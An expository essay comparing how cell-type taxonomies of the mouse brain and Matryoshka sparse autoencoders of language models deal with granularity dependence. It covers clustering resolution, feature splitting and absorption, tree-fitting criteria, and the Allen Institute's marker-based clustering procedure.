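# Hierarchical cell taxonomies and Matryoshka sparse autoencoders as answers to granularity dependence

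## Cell clusters, sparse autoencoder latents and the choice of grain

A cell taxonomy is a nested classification of cells, in which every small group of similar cells belongs to exactly one larger group at each coarser level. Neuroscientists build such taxonomies to find out what kinds of cells make up a brain. A sparse autoencoder is a machine-learning tool that breaks the internal activity of a neural network into a large set of components. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, use it to find out which properties of the input a network represents. They call these properties features. The Matryoshka version, named after the Russian nesting dolls, is trained so that a small set of components can approximately reconstruct the network's activity alone, and the remaining components improve the reconstruction.

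The groups that cell biologists find and the features that interpretability researchers find both depend on how fine a division the analyst chooses. This is called *granularity dependence*, and the fineness of the division is its *grain*. For example, a biologist can divide the cells of the mouse brain into 34 groups or into 5,322. Both fields have responded by keeping coarse and fine divisions together in a hierarchy, but this does not settle whether the hierarchy exists in the cells and the network or comes from the method. The parallel is limited, because a cell goes into one group while a single word of text activates dozens of features at once.

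### From cells to clusters

When a cell uses a gene, it copies the gene into RNA. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts those copies separately for each of thousands to millions of cells. Older methods gave only an average over all the cells in a sample (Zappia and Oshlack, 2018, *Clustering trees*). The output of single-cell sequencing is a table of genes by cells. One much-used example, with 33,694 genes and 3,951 cells from human blood, appears in *Clustering*, a handbook chapter from Bioconductor, an open-source project for biological data analysis.

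The table doesn't label cells by type, so the analyst clusters them into groups with similar gene expression, usually by building a graph. The analyst first compresses the thousands of gene values into far fewer summary dimensions, so that each cell becomes a point in space. The software then finds the *k* nearest neighbours of every cell and links two cells if they share a neighbour, giving the link more weight if that neighbour is close to both. Finally, an algorithm searches the graph for communities, which are sets of cells with more connections among themselves than to cells outside. Each community is a cluster, and every cell belongs to exactly one.

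The number of clusters depends on *k*, the number of neighbours. Bioconductor's analysis of the blood data produced 27 clusters with 5 neighbours, 16 with 10 and 10 with 50, because adding neighbours makes the graph more tightly connected and the communities broader. With *k* held at 10, changing only the rule for drawing and weighting the links raised the count from 16 to as many as 21. Some community-finding algorithms also give finer clusters than others on the same graph.

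Many programs also have an explicit dial for grain, the resolution. One common objective for community detection, the constant Potts model, shows how it works. The algorithm looks for the division of cells that maximises

$$Q=\sum_c\left[e_c-\gamma\binom{n_c}{2}\right],$$

where $e_c$ is the number of links inside cluster $c$, $n_c$ is the number of cells in it, and $\gamma$ is the resolution. Merging two clusters $a$ and $b$ changes $Q$ by $e_{ab}-\gamma\,n_a n_b$, where $e_{ab}$ counts the links between them. The merger therefore pays only if the density of links between the two, $e_{ab}/(n_a n_b)$, is greater than $\gamma$. At a resolution close to zero any connected set of cells collapses into one cluster, and as $\gamma$ rises, groups with thinner and thinner gaps between them come apart. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*,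 describe the resolution in just this way, as a threshold on density, and began their own clustering from a value that puts all the cells together.

Zappia and Oshlack clustered a second set of blood cells, 2,700 in all, at a range of resolutions. At 0.1, the cells fell into four main groups. At 0.6, the value that the software's tutorial mostly uses, naive CD4 T cells, which have not yet met the molecule they respond to, still shared a cluster with memory CD4 T cells, which have. The two types separated at 0.8. Immunologists already knew of this distinction, so an analyst who stopped at 0.6 would have missed a real difference. But at the highest resolutions, up to 5, new clusters drew their members from several lower-resolution clusters at once, which Zappia and Oshlack take as a sign that the new groups probably do not exist. This mixing also means that clusterings run separately at two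 resolutions need not nest.

A single setting can produce different grains in different parts of the data. Where cells are densely packed in the space, a path through the graph needs more steps to cover the same distance, so the algorithm is more likely to split the region into subclusters, whether they reflect structure or noise. Bioconductor warns that this can make the cells seem more varied than they are.

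Analysts choose a resolution partly by scoring and partly by judgement. *Single-cell analysis of chromatin accessibility in the adult mouse brain*, a 2023 atlas of which stretches of DNA are open in each cell, tested values from 0.1 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The researchers compared the results by the silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer cells lie to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster, and then checked the plots by eye. Bioconductor compares clustering to a microscope and holds that asking for the true number of clusters is usually as meaningless as asking for the best magnification. Zappia and Oshlack, however, think some clusterings contain more groups than the data do. These positions are compatible up to a point, because several resolutions can be legitimate even if not all of them are.

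### From activations to latents

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, the list has 768 entries. A single entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. A widely held explanation is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, with each feature a direction in the space of activations and many of these directions overlapping. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys this explanation at length.

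A sparse autoencoder tries to pull those directions apart. It is a second, smaller network that rebuilds the activations of the first from a few active units out of a large set. The units are called latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the encoder and decoder as

$$f(x)=\sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x+b^{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W^{\text{dec}}f(x)+b^{\text{dec}}.$$

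Here $x$ is the list of activations. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix, adds a constant, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero and allows no negative values. This gives $f(x)$, which has one number per latent, and a latent is active on an input if its number is above zero. The decoder multiplies each column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ by its latent's number and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Each latent therefore has both a set of inputs on which it is active, from which researchers guess its meaning, and a direction that it contributes to the reconstruction.

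Training minimises a loss with two main parts,

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,S(f(x)),$$

the squared error of the reconstruction and a penalty $S$ that grows as more latents are active or as they are more strongly active. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. Raising it leaves fewer latents active and a worse reconstruction. The average number of latents active on an input is the L0, and some designs fix it directly by keeping only the largest activations.

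The other main setting is dictionary size, the total number of latents. Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling the size each time from 768 latents to 98,304. The mean squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 over the series, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. A larger dictionary gives a better reconstruction with about the same number of active latents because it contains more specialised latents.

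### Splitting, absorption and composition

The side effects of that specialisation all follow from the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network represents a comma as the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for "punctuation mark" and one for "comma in particular". A dictionary with a latent for each reconstructs the comma perfectly, with activations that add up to 2. A single latent that points along the sum reconstructs it equally well and, if its direction is also a unit vector, has an activation of only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The single latent therefore has a lower penalty, whether the penalty counts active latents or adds up their activations.

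When the same logic applies across a whole category, it produces *feature splitting*, in which narrower latents replace a general one as the dictionary grows. For example, separate latents for periods, question marks and commas replace a latent for punctuation marks. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) points out that the general direction survives as a component of each narrower one. But no latent is active on punctuation in general any more, even if the language model itself uses that category.

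In *feature absorption*, the general latent remains but stops activating on cases that a narrower latent has taken over. Bussmann and colleagues found an example in a small model they had trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent was active on female words and names, including "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, "Lily" had its own latent, and the matching general latent no longer responded to it. This is arguably worse than a clean split, because the general latent still looks intact on most examples and its label doesn't mention the exceptions.

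*Feature composition* combines concepts when neither is a more specific version of the other, such as "red" and "triangle". With a latent for "red triangle", one latent is active instead of two whenever the two concepts occur together. For three colours and three shapes, a dictionary needs six latents to represent them separately, and two are active on any coloured shape. If it instead has nine latents, one for each combination, only one is active. The number of combinations grows as a product, so ten colours and ten shapes need twenty separate latents but a hundred combined ones. A larger dictionary has room for more of these combinations, which is why adding latents tends to make the distortion worse.

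### How much of a larger dictionary is new

Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only split and recombine what smaller ones contain. If so, the choice of grain would be a matter of convenience, because a small dictionary would lose only detail. They compared the 1,536-latent dictionary with the 768-latent one. For each latent in the larger dictionary, they found the closest decoder direction in the smaller one by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a latent as novel if its best match scored below 0.7. By this test, 657 of the 1,536 latents, about 43%, were novel. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary scored only around 0.3.

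Reconstruction error, as well as geometry, supports the label "novel". When the researchers inserted all 657 latents into the smaller dictionary, its error fell by almost 10%, because the latents supplied information it had been missing. Inserting them also raised L0, but the extra latents alone don't explain the improvement. Inserting latents from above the threshold tended to increase the error, because they duplicated information already in the dictionary.

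The remaining 879 latents had at least one close counterpart. If each of the 768 older latents kept a counterpart of its own, at most 111 of the added latents could be extra versions of old ones, so most of the capacity added in this first doubling would have gone to new material rather than splitting. Some published figures give the opposite impression. Bussmann and colleagues put the novel share at one-third, and *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask, 2024), an earlier write-up of the same experiment, puts it at about 35%, though it also gives the count of 657.

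The exact figure deserves some caution because it depends on a cutoff that the analyst sets. Bussmann and Leask admit that they chose 0.7 "somewhat arbitrarily", and the later paper uses 0.4 for a pair of larger dictionaries trained on Google's Gemma 2. To check whether size was responsible for the result, Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal size and found that 94% of latents had a match, so chance variation between training runs explains little of the 43%. This may not hold for large dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that only 30% of the features were shared.

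Leask and colleagues then tested whether the latents of a large dictionary are basic units or compounds. They trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, so that it rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions from about four of 2,304 "meta-latents". The meta-latents for the Albert Einstein latent included science, famous people and Germany. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, which suggests that fine latents are partly built from coarse ones. The meta-latents explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest may be what distinguishes Einstein's latent from that of any other famous German scientist.

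They conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of features that cannot be broken down further, because small dictionaries omit some features and large ones combine several in one latent. The experiments cover two language models and no very large dictionaries, but the loss itself favours compound latents, and increasing the dictionary size alone would be unlikely to change that.

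### Why the grain matters

A count of types or features means little unless one knows the grain. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, sorted about 4.0 million cells from the mouse brain into 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters, and each of these numbers is a reasonable count of the kinds of cell they found. Langlieb and colleagues, using a separate set of about 4.4 million cell nuclei, kept dividing clusters as long as at least three marker genes distinguished them, and ended with 4,998. A stricter or looser rule would presumably have changed the total. With sparse autoencoders, the researcher controls the count even more directly, setting the number of latents before training, whereas the number of clusters depends on both the chosen resolution and the data.

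The choice also determines what an analyst can study afterwards. In the blood data, the clustering at 0.6 has no group for memory T cells, while the one at 0.8 has no group that combines memory and naive cells. Testing whether a drug affects CD4 T cells in general therefore requires a different clustering from testing whether it affects memory cells. Similarly, a large dictionary for a language model may have no single latent for punctuation, and a small one will have none for "make sure". When Leask and colleagues used single latents to predict known properties of text, such as the sentiment of a review, the best dictionary size varied between datasets. These problems are hard to detect from the usual scores because, as Shi and colleagues note, a sparse autoencoder can score well while splitting one feature of the network into several latents.

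The standard remedy in both fields has been to run the method at many settings and pick one. For sparse autoencoders, this means training many models and still ending up with a single grain. A clustering gives every cell one label, so it cannot include both general and specific types. To keep several grains, biologists have to add further levels of labels, as Yao and colleagues did with their four. In a sparse autoencoder, a general latent and a specific one can be active together, but the sparsity penalty discourages this. Bussmann and colleagues therefore changed the loss to require the early latents to reconstruct the input without the later ones.

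## What it means for a hierarchy to be in the data

Yao and colleagues labeled the cells of the mouse brain at four levels, and a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder learns an ordered set of latents. Both the labels and the latents are called hierarchies, but they are different kinds of object. Researchers use "hierarchy" for at least four things, and evidence that the data contain one of them is often no evidence for the others.

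### Four kinds of hierarchy

A *nested partition* divides the same items into groups at several levels of detail, with each finer group entirely inside one coarser group. Counties within states within a country are an example. The partition records which items belong together, but not how different two groups are.

A *dendrogram*, or similarity tree, joins items into groups and groups into larger groups, and the height of each join represents the dissimilarity between the two sides. Cutting the tree at one height gives a partition, and cuts at different heights always give nested partitions. The nested partitions alone do not determine the heights of the joins.

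An *is-a order* runs from general to specific, so that whatever falls under a child also falls under its parent. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, represent this order as a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a hierarchy without loops in which an item may have several parents, whereas in a tree it has at most one. In their running example, "tennis racket" is a child of "tennis". They require the inputs with a tennis racket to lie within the inputs that have to do with tennis, even though a racket is not a kind of tennis. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, build the same idea into their theory by defining a concept as a set of examples, so that one concept falls under another when its set lies inside the other's.

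An *order of importance* ranks components by how much of the data they account for. Principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, produces such a ranking by finding the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. In a table of body measurements, the first direction might be overall size and the second leg length relative to the trunk. Relative leg length is not a kind of size, so the ranking does not show which components are parents or children of others.

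Yao and colleagues sort cells into a nested partition. They made the nesting strict by assigning all the clusters of a subclass to the same class. This gives an is-a order over cells, since any cell in a cluster is also in the cluster's subclass and class. They also publish a separate dendrogram of the 338 subclasses, and they sort the classes into seven "neighbourhoods", which they leave out of the hierarchy because these overlap and do not strictly follow the distances between types. The scheme does not rank groups by importance.

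A Matryoshka dictionary orders its latents by importance. Each prefix, meaning the first *m* latents for some chosen *m*, has to work alone, so training favours putting the latents that reduce the error most at the front. But the dictionary doesn't assign parents, and a late latent may be a narrower version of an early one or represent something unrelated but rarer. To get an is-a order, Grandien and colleagues had to build a graph after training, linking latents according to how often one was active when another was. The usual check on such a link is *activation coverage*, the share of the child's active inputs on which the supposed parent is also active. But a pair enters the graph only if this share is high enough, so high coverage in the finished graph is partly a result of that selection rule.

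### When distances fit a tree

A dendrogram makes a claim that one can check against the distances alone. Let $d(x,y)$ be the height at which $x$ and $y$ first join. Among any three items, two join first and the third then joins both of them at the same, usually greater, height. The distances therefore satisfy the *ultrametric inequality*,

$$d(x,y)\le\max\{d(x,z),\,d(z,y)\}.$$

A dendrogram can exactly reproduce the measured distances between real items, such as differences in gene expression, if the two largest distances among any three items are always equal.

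That is a strict demand, because it puts every item at the same depth below the root. A looser one allows branches of any length and takes the distance between two items to be the length of the path between them. Such distances satisfy the *four-point condition*: for any four items $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$,

$$d(p,q)+d(r,s)\le\max\{d(p,r)+d(q,s),\;d(p,s)+d(q,r)\}.$$

Four items can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the two distances within its pairs. The condition is that the two largest sums are equal. In a tree, two of the items hang from one end of a middle branch and two from the other. Two of the splits pair each item with one across the branch, so both paths include the branch, and these splits give the same total. The third split pairs items on the same side, so neither path includes the branch and the sum is smaller. (If the middle branch has no length,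 all three sums are equal.) Buneman proved in 1974 that the converse also holds, so a finite set of distances exactly fits some tree if and only if it meets this condition. *A note on generalized four-point inequality* (2024) calls this result Buneman's criterion.

*Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) shows that every ultrametric satisfies the four-point condition, which in turn implies the triangle inequality. The second implication follows from setting $s=r$, and neither converse holds.

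Noisy measurements almost never satisfy either condition exactly, so analysts measure how close they come. *Computational Tools for Evaluating Phylogenetic and Hierarchical Clustering Trees* (2010) proposes using the smallest $\delta$ for which the two largest sums differ by at most $2\delta$ in every set of four. This $\delta$ is zero for a perfect tree, but it measures the worst case, so four badly fitting items are enough to raise it. The *cophenetic correlation* instead measures average fit. It is the Pearson correlation between the original distances and the heights at which the same pairs first join in the dendrogram, and it equals 1 when the heights increase exactly linearly with the distances.

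### Four types from two attributes

Suppose that neurons differ in only two ways. They are excitatory or inhibitory, and they come from the front or the back of the brain. That makes four types, EF, EB, IF and IB. Let the distance between two types be the number of attributes that differ, so that EF is 1 away from EB and from IF, and 2 away from IB. The three sums are

$$\begin{aligned}
d(EF,IB)+d(EB,IF)&=2+2=4,\\
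d(EF,EB)+d(IF,IB)&=1+1=2,\\
d(EF,IF)+d(EB,IB)&=1+1=2.
\end{aligned}$$

The two largest sums are 4 and 2, so no tree fits, whatever its branch lengths. The smallest workable $\delta$ is 1, half the greatest distance in the data.

Average-linkage clustering, a common way to build dendrograms, still returns a tree. It repeatedly merges the two closest groups, taking the distance between groups to be the mean distance between their members. Here four pairs tie for closest, at a distance of 1. If the software merges the two excitatory types first, each inhibitory type is then 1.5 from that pair and 1 from the other inhibitory type, so the inhibitory types merge next. The two pairs then join at a height of (1 + 2 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1.5. The resulting dendrogram divides neurons into excitatory and inhibitory, and each of those into front and back.

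If the software had broken the tie the other way, front and back would have been the main division. *mdendro* (2023), which describes a software package for hierarchical clustering, warns that users can get structurally different dendrograms just by reordering their data. The package also has a method that merges all tied groups together, which would put these four types into one group in a single step, with no nesting.

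The cophenetic correlation is 0.5 for either of the two tidy trees, which should make an analyst suspicious, but a small change to the example removes this warning. Suppose the excitatory–inhibitory difference involves three times as many genes as the front–back difference, so it counts as 3 instead of 1. Types that differ in both ways are now 4 apart, and the sums are 8, 6 and 2. No tree fits, and $\delta$ is still 1. But ties no longer affect the result, so average linkage always puts the excitatory–inhibitory division at the top, and the cophenetic correlation rises to about 0.94.

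The attributes still cross completely. Every combination exists, and moving from front to back changes an excitatory neuron exactly as much as an inhibitory one. The tree shows only that one attribute contributes more to the distance than the other. These weights depend partly on the analyst, who chooses which genes to include in the distance. Yao and colleagues tried grouping their clusters with all 8,460 marker genes and with only the 534 that code for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on and off. They kept the grouping based on transcription factors.

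A low correlation can mislead too. *Versatile linkage* (2019) compares clustering methods and reports correlations very close to 0 for one of them at a setting that produces almost flat trees, while other methods scored higher on the same data. The correlation therefore reflects the tree, the distance and the clustering method together, and it alone can't show how the data are structured.

### Recovered and imposed hierarchies

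A hierarchy is *imposed* if the method would return one whatever the data. It is *recovered* if there is evidence for it that the method did not build in. A hierarchy can be both. Average linkage makes a dendrogram out of any table of distances, but if the distances come from a perfect tree, the nesting it returns is also in the data. Most methods in both fields impose some order, so it is more useful to ask whether anything else supports the result. The answer can differ between levels of the same scheme. For example, the classes of a cell taxonomy might be recovered but not its supertypes.

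Biologists have had this argument about species. Darwin took it as a fact that organisms fall into groups within groups, and explained this by branching descent. Doolittle and Bapteste (2007), in *Pattern pluralism and the Tree of Life hypothesis*, object that he and his successors then counted the same pattern as part of the proof. Adding species to a tree of fruit flies gives it more branches but doesn't strengthen the claim that a branching process produced it, especially when the software can only output trees. By the same reasoning, sequencing another million cells and clustering them in the same way would add branches to a cell taxonomy without showing that its levels are real.

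Four tests can do better.

The analyst runs the whole procedure on control data that have no hierarchy and compares the results. If the control is made by shuffling each gene's values among the cells independently, the cell types disappear, so beating it shows only that the real data contain groups. A more demanding control keeps the groups and removes the nesting, as the four crossed types do. Grandien and colleagues compared their graphs with randomly chosen latents and links, and one design that builds in parents scored close to chance on whether its latents were coherent. That comparison tests the links, but testing the training method itself would require training a dictionary on data with no hierarchy and seeing whether a convincing hierarchy appeared.

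A real hierarchy should be stable when the animals, the random starting weights or the clustering resolution change. The tree for the equally weighted attributes fails this test because reordering the rows can swap its upper and lower levels. The tree for the unequally weighted attributes passes, but only because the same bias affects every run. Testing for stability can therefore rule out accidents, but it can't show whether a consistent result comes from the data or from a consistent bias in the method.

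A hierarchy can be tested against evidence that the method did not use. The microbiologist Carl Woese, whose reasoning Doolittle and Bapteste discuss, saw that if bacteria had swapped genes freely, trees built from different genes would contradict one another, so agreement between the trees would be evidence for the hierarchy. For cells, the outside evidence can be location, shape or electrical behaviour. The Cell Ontology is a shared catalogue of cell types. According to *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics*, its curators look for such evidence wherever possible before they accept a type defined by gene expression, and they treat every match as a hypothesis.

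This independence is only partial, though. Yao and colleagues preferred the transcription-factor genes because the resulting groups agreed better with what biologists already knew about cells' location and lineage, and they adjusted borderline groups by hand while looking at maps of where the cells lie. The finished groups therefore match location partly because they were chosen to.

**Comparison with rival structures.** A tree may fit reasonably well and still be a poor description if something else fits better. In the example, two crossed attributes account for every distance exactly, and so does a DAG in which IF has two parents, "inhibitory" and "front". A gradient is another rival. Four items evenly spaced along a line give sums of 4, 4 and 2, so they pass the four-point condition, because a line is a tree that never branches. They fail the ultrametric inequality, since the first three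 items are 1, 1 and 2 apart. An analyst who checks only the four-point condition could mistake a continuum for a branching hierarchy.

Every tree is also a DAG, so the best DAG always fits the data used to choose it at least as well as the best tree does. A fair comparison therefore has to test whether the extra parents improve the fit on held-out data. Yao and colleagues call the relationships between cell types "both hierarchical and multidimensional", and supplement their tree with a diagram that links any two subclasses if more than 5% of the nearest neighbours of one belong to the other.

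### What the hierarchy is supposed to be in

Before running any of these tests, one has to decide what the hierarchy is meant to describe. A taxonomy of cells might describe their gene expression, their descent during development, or what they do. Descent differs from the other two because its tree doesn't depend on a clustering algorithm. As Doyle (2022) points out in *Cell types as species*, every cell comes from the division of one earlier cell, so the lineage of a body is a tree, apart from occasional cell fusions. Whether gene expression follows that tree is still an open question.

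Bandler, Vitali and colleagues (2021), in *Single-cell delineation of lineage and genetic identity in the mouse brain*, measured lineage and gene expression in the same cells. They injected viruses into the brains of mouse embryos, each carrying one of a very large number of DNA barcodes. An infected cell passes its barcode to all its descendants. After birth, the researchers sequenced 65,700 cells, reading the barcode along with the gene expression. They then built two dendrograms of cell types, one based on similarity of expression and the other on how the types shared barcodes.

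The expression and lineage dendrograms disagreed. Seven clusters of astrocytes, a kind of support cell, formed a single branch by expression but mostly fell on different branches by lineage. Conversely, six clusters of inhibitory neurons from places as far apart as the olfactory bulb and the amygdala shared ancestors despite very different gene expression. The lineage dendrogram is a statistical summary, also made by hierarchical clustering, rather than a record of actual cell divisions. The barcodes behind it were introduced at embryonic day 14.5, so it misses any relationship that ended earlier. But these limitations can't easily explain all of the disagreement, because individual barcodes turned up in very different kinds of neuron.

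Excitatory neurons of the mouse cortex show an even weaker link between lineage and gene expression. *Cell type composition and circuit organization of clonally related excitatory neurons* reports that two neurons descended from one labelled progenitor were no more likely to have the same expression type than two unrelated neighbours (p = 0.70). In the fruit fly, by contrast, Allen, Neville and colleagues (2025) traced eight populations defined by gene expression in *A high-resolution atlas of the brain predicts lineage and birth order*, and all eight were hemilineages, each consisting of one of the two sets of neurons that a single stem cell produces. A tree of gene expression can therefore serve as a rough family tree in the fly's central brain, but mouse biologists have to check whether the two trees match.

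A hierarchy could also group cells by function, which doesn't always follow lineage. Doyle notes that different lineages of blood cells can produce cells that do the same job. Yao and colleagues have evolution in mind when they compare their scheme to the Linnaean classification of species. An evolutionary tree, in which one ancestral cell type gives rise to several over millions of years, is different from the developmental tree of a single embryo.

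A hierarchy of sparse autoencoder latents could likewise describe the world, the text or images that the network learned from, or the network's own computation. An example from Grandien and colleagues shows the difference. They trained a Matryoshka-style dictionary on the activations of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and found a latent for "pool" whose children included swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. This grouping is wrong about the world, because a billiard table is not a body of water, but it is reasonable for English captions, which use the word "pool" for both. It also seems to describe CLIP's activations, which place images of both kinds of pool close together.

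Activation patterns alone cannot show whether CLIP uses "pool" as a unit when it computes anything. One way to find out would be to suppress the parent's direction in the activations and see whether the model's treatment of swimming pools and billiards changes together. Zhang and colleagues make a related point about their own lattice of concepts, cautioning that it records the order that the activations induce and "not necessarily" the order of human meanings.

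A hierarchy can also be correct about the world but wrong about the model. Whales are mammals, but if a language model processed "whale" mostly the way it processes "shark", a tree of latents that put whales under mammals would misdescribe the model. So a researcher who judges a hierarchy of latents by whether it looks sensible is testing it against the world, or against common ways of talking about the world, even if the aim was to understand the model.

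### Usefulness and inference

One might answer that a classification can be legitimate without being discovered. O'Malley and Koonin, in *How stands the Tree of Life a century and a half after The Origin?*, hold that the tree of life can usefully organise data without expressing any fundamental truth about evolution. Doolittle and Bapteste go further with what they call pattern pluralism, the view that different representations can be appropriate, and even true, for different organisms, scales or purposes. In cell biology, Doyle quotes Allon Klein as saying that the concept of cell type is "poorly defined and incredibly useful".

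Working with classes rather than subclasses is only a choice of granularity. Once the classes are defined, it is true that a particular cell belongs to a particular class. A shared scheme also lets laboratories compare results, even if they could have agreed on a different one.

Drawing conclusions from a grouping requires that it follow some shared cause, and its convenience for looking things up is no reason to think that it does. A biologist who learns that two clusters belong to one class may want to infer that the same regulatory genes control them, or that a drug that acts on one will act on the other. An interpretability researcher may want to infer that suppressing a parent latent will change the model's behaviour on everything its children represent. Darwin contrasted the natural groups of organisms with the constellations. Sailors have steered by constellations for thousands of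 years, but an astronomer can't infer from the grouping that the stars of Orion all formed together.

A grouping that keeps predicting facts nobody used in making it has independent evidence in its favor, and the more varied those facts are, the harder it is to attribute its success to the method. How much evidence a hierarchy needs then depends on its use. Grandien and colleagues observe that someone who only wants to browse the concepts in a dictionary can worry less about whether parents and children are active together. This matters more to someone who wants to steer a model by adjusting a parent latent, because a parent that is inactive whenever its children are active gives no control over them.

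## How the Allen Institute built four nested levels for the mouse brain

Yao and colleagues built the taxonomy in two stages. Their software first split the cells repeatedly until it reached the clusters. They then grouped these clusters into supertypes, subclasses and classes by a separate procedure, with different genes and a good deal of revision by hand. They did not use the tree produced by the splitting for these upper levels.

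### From seven million cells to four million

The researchers divided mouse brains into the regions of a standard atlas and separated the tissue into single cells. They sequenced 2,492,084 cells from 95 mice with one version of a commercial kit from 10x Genomics, and 4,466,283 cells from 222 mice with the next version. The total is about 5% of the number of cells in one mouse brain. Most of the mice carried a fluorescent label in their neurons, and the researchers sorted most of the samples for labelled cells, so neurons are overrepresented. This may partly explain why 5,205 of the final 5,322 clusters are neuronal, although many non-neuronal cell types also vary less from region to region.

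Separating the cells of an adult brain damages many of them. A damaged cell leaks RNA, and two cells caught in the same droplet (a doublet) give a mixed profile, so either can be mistaken for a new type or an intermediate between known ones. The researchers therefore scored every cell on the number of genes detected, how likely it was to be a doublet, and its expression of 62 genes that are highly active in nearly all healthy cells. The cut-offs differed between kinds of cell, with most neurons needing 2,000 detected genes. To choose the cut-offs, the researchers first matched each cell to a preliminary version of the taxonomy, so the final version depends partly on the preliminary one.

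These filters removed 43% of the cells from the newer kit and 29% from the older one, leaving about 4.3 million. Yao and colleagues think the losses were uneven because large neurons, such as the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, break more easily. The taxonomy may miss or poorly distinguish some types in the midbrain and hindbrain.

### When two groups count as two clusters

The clustering ran without human intervention. In each round, the software selects the genes that vary most among the cells being clustered, uses them to build a nearest-neighbour graph, and divides the graph with the Leiden algorithm, a community-detection method. It then merges groups that are too similar and repeats the procedure within each remaining group until no new split remains after merging. Selecting new genes in every round helps because a gene that separates two kinds of hypothalamic neuron may be of little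 use for distinguishing neurons from blood vessel cells.

The grain of the clusters depends mainly on what counts as too alike. Let $q_1$ be the share of cells in one group in which a gene is detected, and $q_2$ the share in the other group, where it is rarer. The gene is an on–off marker for the pair if it meets four conditions:

- $q_1$ is at least 0.5, or 0.4 in data from the older kit.
- $(q_1-q_2)/q_1$ is greater than 0.7.
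- The gene's expression differs more than twofold between the groups.
- The *p*-value for the difference, adjusted for the number of genes tested, is below 0.01.

"On–off" is an approximation. A gene found in 50% of one group can still appear in almost 15% of the other, and a gene found in 90% can appear in almost 27%.

The software then adds up the evidence. According to scrattch.hicat's *de_param*, a page of documentation for the Allen Institute's clustering software, the score for two groups *A* and *B* is

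$$S(A,B)=\sum_g \min\left(-\log_{10}p_g,\;20\right),$$

where $p_g$ is the adjusted *p*-value of gene $g$. Yao and colleagues required a score of 150. Since no gene can add more than 20, seven genes give at most 140, and a pair of clusters needs at least eight. Weaker evidence takes more genes. If every marker had an adjusted *p*-value of $10^{-5}$, the pair would need thirty.

The rule requires every cluster to have its own markers, which helps prevent a region from being split only because its cells are densely packed. But it also favours differences in which genes are expressed over differences in how strongly they are expressed. Two groups that express the same genes at different levels stay together if those genes are detectable in most cells of both, however many genes are involved.

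Sequencing more cells can also produce more clusters at the same threshold, because the *p*-value for a given difference in expression shrinks as the groups grow. The same difference may fail the test with twenty cells and pass it with two hundred. The cap of 20 limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

The threshold of 150 is a convention. It is the default in scrattch.hicat, and the documentation recommends lowering it to 100 for cell nuclei, where sequencing detects fewer genes. So the recommended threshold depends on how sensitive the measurement is, and no biological argument makes eight genes the mark of a cell type. The required number of genes also means little on its own. Langlieb and colleagues required only three, but they used different cells and a different definition of a marker, and they found slightly fewer clusters.

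Some noise clusters pass the test. A cluster of doublets from types *B* and *C* has the markers of both, so it differs from each of them by many genes. The software looked for these trios, but kept the suspect cluster if *B* and *C* were closely related, because it might be a real transitional type. It also flagged clusters that looked like degraded copies of others, with far fewer RNA molecules and at most one gene of their own. It flagged one of the two Purkinje clusters for this reason. The researchers judged the borderline doublets by inspection. They identified 933 noise clusters in the newer data and 201 in the older. They accidentally left the 201 in when they combined the datasets, though later checks caught most of those cells.

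### Merging two chemistries

The two kits use different chemistry, and the researchers sequenced the newer samples more deeply, at about 83,000 reads per cell compared with 54,000. If they had simply pooled the data, cells might have clustered by kit. The kits also cover different tissue. The Allen Institute's tutorial on the released files, *10x RNA-seq gene expression data (part 1)*, lists files from the older kit for the cortex, hippocampal formation, thalamus, hypothalamus and midbrain, among other regions, but none for the cerebellum, pons, medulla, striatum or pallidum.

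The software joined the datasets in one graph by finding each cell's nearest neighbours among cells from the same kit and, separately, among cells from the other. It used straight-line distance within a kit and cosine distance across kits. Cosine distance compares the proportions of two expression profiles and ignores their overall size, so uniformly higher readings from one kit don't affect it. The software then divided the joint graph with the Leiden algorithm and merged groups that lacked enough *conserved* markers. A conserved marker is a gene whose expression differs significantly between groups in one dataset and at least twofold, in the same direction, in the other. The software repeated these steps within each group, as before.

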